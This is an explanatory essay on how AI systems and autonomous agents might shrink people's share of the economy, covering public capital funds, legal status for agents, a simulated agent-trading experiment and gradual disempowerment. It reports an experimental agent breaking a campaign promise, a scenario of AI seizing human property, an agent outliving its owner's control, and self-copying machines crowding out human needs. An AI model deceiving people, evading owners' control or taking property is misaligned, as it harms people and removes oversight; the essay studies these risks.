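People who own machines can live on what the machines earn, but their share of the economy may still shrink. *Growth Without Us*, a preprint by Sharma from August 2026, shows that if the return on wealth equals the growth rate of the economy, people who consume 3% of their wealth a year see their share halve in about 23 years.

To derive it, suppose people have no wages, earn a return *r* on their wealth and consume a fraction *c* of it each year. Their wealth grows at *r* − *c* while the economy grows at *g*, so their share *s* after *t* years is

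*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) × e^((*r* − *g* − *c*)*t*).

If *r* equals *g*, the share shrinks at the rate *c* and halves in (ln 2)/*c* years. With *c* at 3%, that is 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years.

People could still become much richer. If *r* and *g* were both 10%, their wealth would grow by about 7% a year and be five times as large by the time their share had halved.

But *r* can't equal *g* while people own most of the economy, because their own consumption slows its growth. If they owned all of it and consumed 3%, the economy would grow three percentage points more slowly than the return, and their share would stay at 100%. If they owned part of it and the other owners reinvested everything, *g* would equal *r* − *cs*. The time it takes for the share to halve would then depend on how much people owned at the start:

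| People's share at the start | Years until it halves |
|---|---|
| 99% | 154 |
| 90% | 80 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 1% | 23 |

The 23-year figure therefore applies to people who already own little. It also does not hold if they save wages, earn more than the average return, spend less of their wealth or receive wealth through taxes or gifts.

A family living on its savings would lose ground to a billionaire who reinvested everything, just as it would to machines that did. Growiec and colleagues likewise note that whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the profits makes no difference to inequality within a country.

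The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy could be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) objects that this depends on what grows. If growth is mostly in virtual goods while food remains scarce, food prices could rise until people who own only a tiny share can't afford to eat.

Imas's preferred remedy is a public fund that owns part of the country's capital and pays everyone a dividend, like the Alaska Permanent Fund. It would give people money to spend and a continuing stake in the machines. Growiec and colleagues favour a similar policy, universal basic capital, which gives everyone rights to part of the income from capital. Neither proposal lets people sell their stakes, because some of those who sold would soon have neither wages nor capital.

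Such a fund's share of the economy could also shrink over time. If it owned 10% of the economy and paid out 3% of its wealth a year while other owners reinvested everything, it would need new shares worth nearly 0.3% of all capital each year to stay at 10%. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to supply new shares by making large firms transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund. A tax on capital could give people the same income while leaving ownership concentrated, but owners would have more reason to hide their wealth or move it abroad.

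### What agents would need in order to trade

Firms owned by people can already use AI agents to buy from one another. To trade for themselves, agents would need to be able to own property, make binding agreements, make payments, and be held liable for damage they cause.

Trade between strangers also depends on knowing who the other party is. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that legal identity developed as trade and cities grew. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies now have to register before they can sue and be sued, which reassures both sides of a deal. AI agents had no comparable system when Hadfield and Koh wrote, so a supplier might not know whether an agent that cheated it last month had come back under another name.

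Current law lets agents make deals but not own what they earn. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by computer programs even when no person has reviewed the terms. These contracts bind the people or companies using the programs. An agent has no property for a court to seize, and it can't sue a customer who refuses to pay.

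One option Hadfield and Koh consider for making AI agents accountable is to register each one to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and the person or company an agent acts for is usually responsible only for what the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. If someone tells an agent to make a million dollars, it's hard to say which methods they authorised.

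The second option is to make agents legal persons, as companies are. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, but it would need its own assets to pay damages. Legal personhood would let agents own property, and people's share of the economy could then start to fall.

Making payments is the easiest part for an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes an agent that holds its own digital wallet, pays for its own computing and sends the surplus to an owner, whose only means of control is a private key. If the owner died without passing on the key, the heirs might legally own the money but be unable to reach it, and the agent could keep trading.

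In an experiment from August 2026, Zhang and Shang (2026, *AI Agent Economics*) tested whether agents would start to deal with one another without being told to. The experiment placed six identical agents in a small simulated world. Each started with 38 units of energy, used three a day plus a small amount each time it called the model, and shut down permanently when it ran out. Agents could earn more energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles, with three available each day. They could also talk, hold elections and give each other energy.

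In one test world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers. Many of these kept another agent running for at least one more day, and some were loans. In half of these worlds, the agents elected a leader to assign the puzzles, and candidates began promising work in return for votes. One winner later admitted breaking its promise to a supporter.

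Another 12 worlds ran under changed rules. In four worlds where running out of energy no longer stopped the agents, they made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, but they still competed over who got the work.

This is good evidence that agents can lend and bargain without instructions, but weak evidence that they could run an economy. Agents in the 12 main worlds started with a total of 2,736 units of energy and produced only 944 more, so they relied mostly on what Zhang and Shang had given them. With one resource and one kind of work, they had little reason to specialise. The software also enforced every balance, so agents didn't have to guard against theft.

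### Growth that people don't own

Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy that might follow if AI systems controlled their own earnings. People and autonomous AI both accumulate capital, and the AI respects human property. The machine economy grows much faster, so people's share of the total tends towards zero. Inequality among people might even fall, because they would all live in the slower-growing economy. If the two economies then competed for land, energy or minerals, a sufficiently capable AI might stop respecting human property and take everything.

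Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into handing this control to AI systems, which would not need to seize it by force. A firm might want its managers to approve every large decision, but a rival that let AI decide in seconds could take its customers.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), extends this argument beyond firms. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. This can happen without any AI system planning it. Growiec and colleagues mostly ask who owns the machines, but this argument also raises the question of why anyone would go on protecting those owners.

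A common reply is that people can delegate decisions and keep ownership. Millions of people have pensions invested in companies they know nothing about, and the companies still pay them. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they could also watch managers, explain proposed laws and warn their owners when the owners were losing influence. Competition would then select the best-run firms, but people would still receive the profits.

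This reply is strong as long as courts and governments enforce people's claims. Pension savers can rely on the law partly because governments need their votes and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need might disappear, and loyal AI advisers would help only if people could still act on their advice. Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial comparison, since they need less from their citizens. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. That suggests people would do better to secure their ownership and political rights before they stop being needed.

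### Output that nobody wants

National accounts would record growth in the economy of robots and solar arrays. The factories make $44,000 more than they use up in the first year and $55,000 more in the second, and all of this surplus counts as investment. Household consumption is zero in both years.

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that it was never a theory of value. Repairing the damage from a cyberattack can add to GDP, while unpaid care for a sick parent does not. The paper proposes keeping GDP and adding accounts of whether people live better, how fairly they share the gains and whether the gains last.

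*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes judging a fully automated economy by a simpler standard, whether it provides what people choose to buy. Robots and solar arrays would count only as far as they helped to make those things. But the standard weights purchases by price, so it leaves out the needs of people with no money, even for food, while counting a rich person's tenth yacht.

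Markets might not keep production in line with what people want. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some faulty machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell which ones they are. In every stable outcome, the faulty machines take over, machines make only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Better inspection could prevent this, which gives people another reason to keep checking what AI produces.

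Low consumption alone doesn't make growth worthless, because people may be investing for later. If the owners of the two factories reinvested everything for ten years, they would have about nine times as many robots and arrays. The growth would be worth something to them if they could then use those machines to build houses or grow food. If the factories belonged to nobody, or the owners could no longer redirect them, output could keep rising by 25% a year without ever being useful to anyone.
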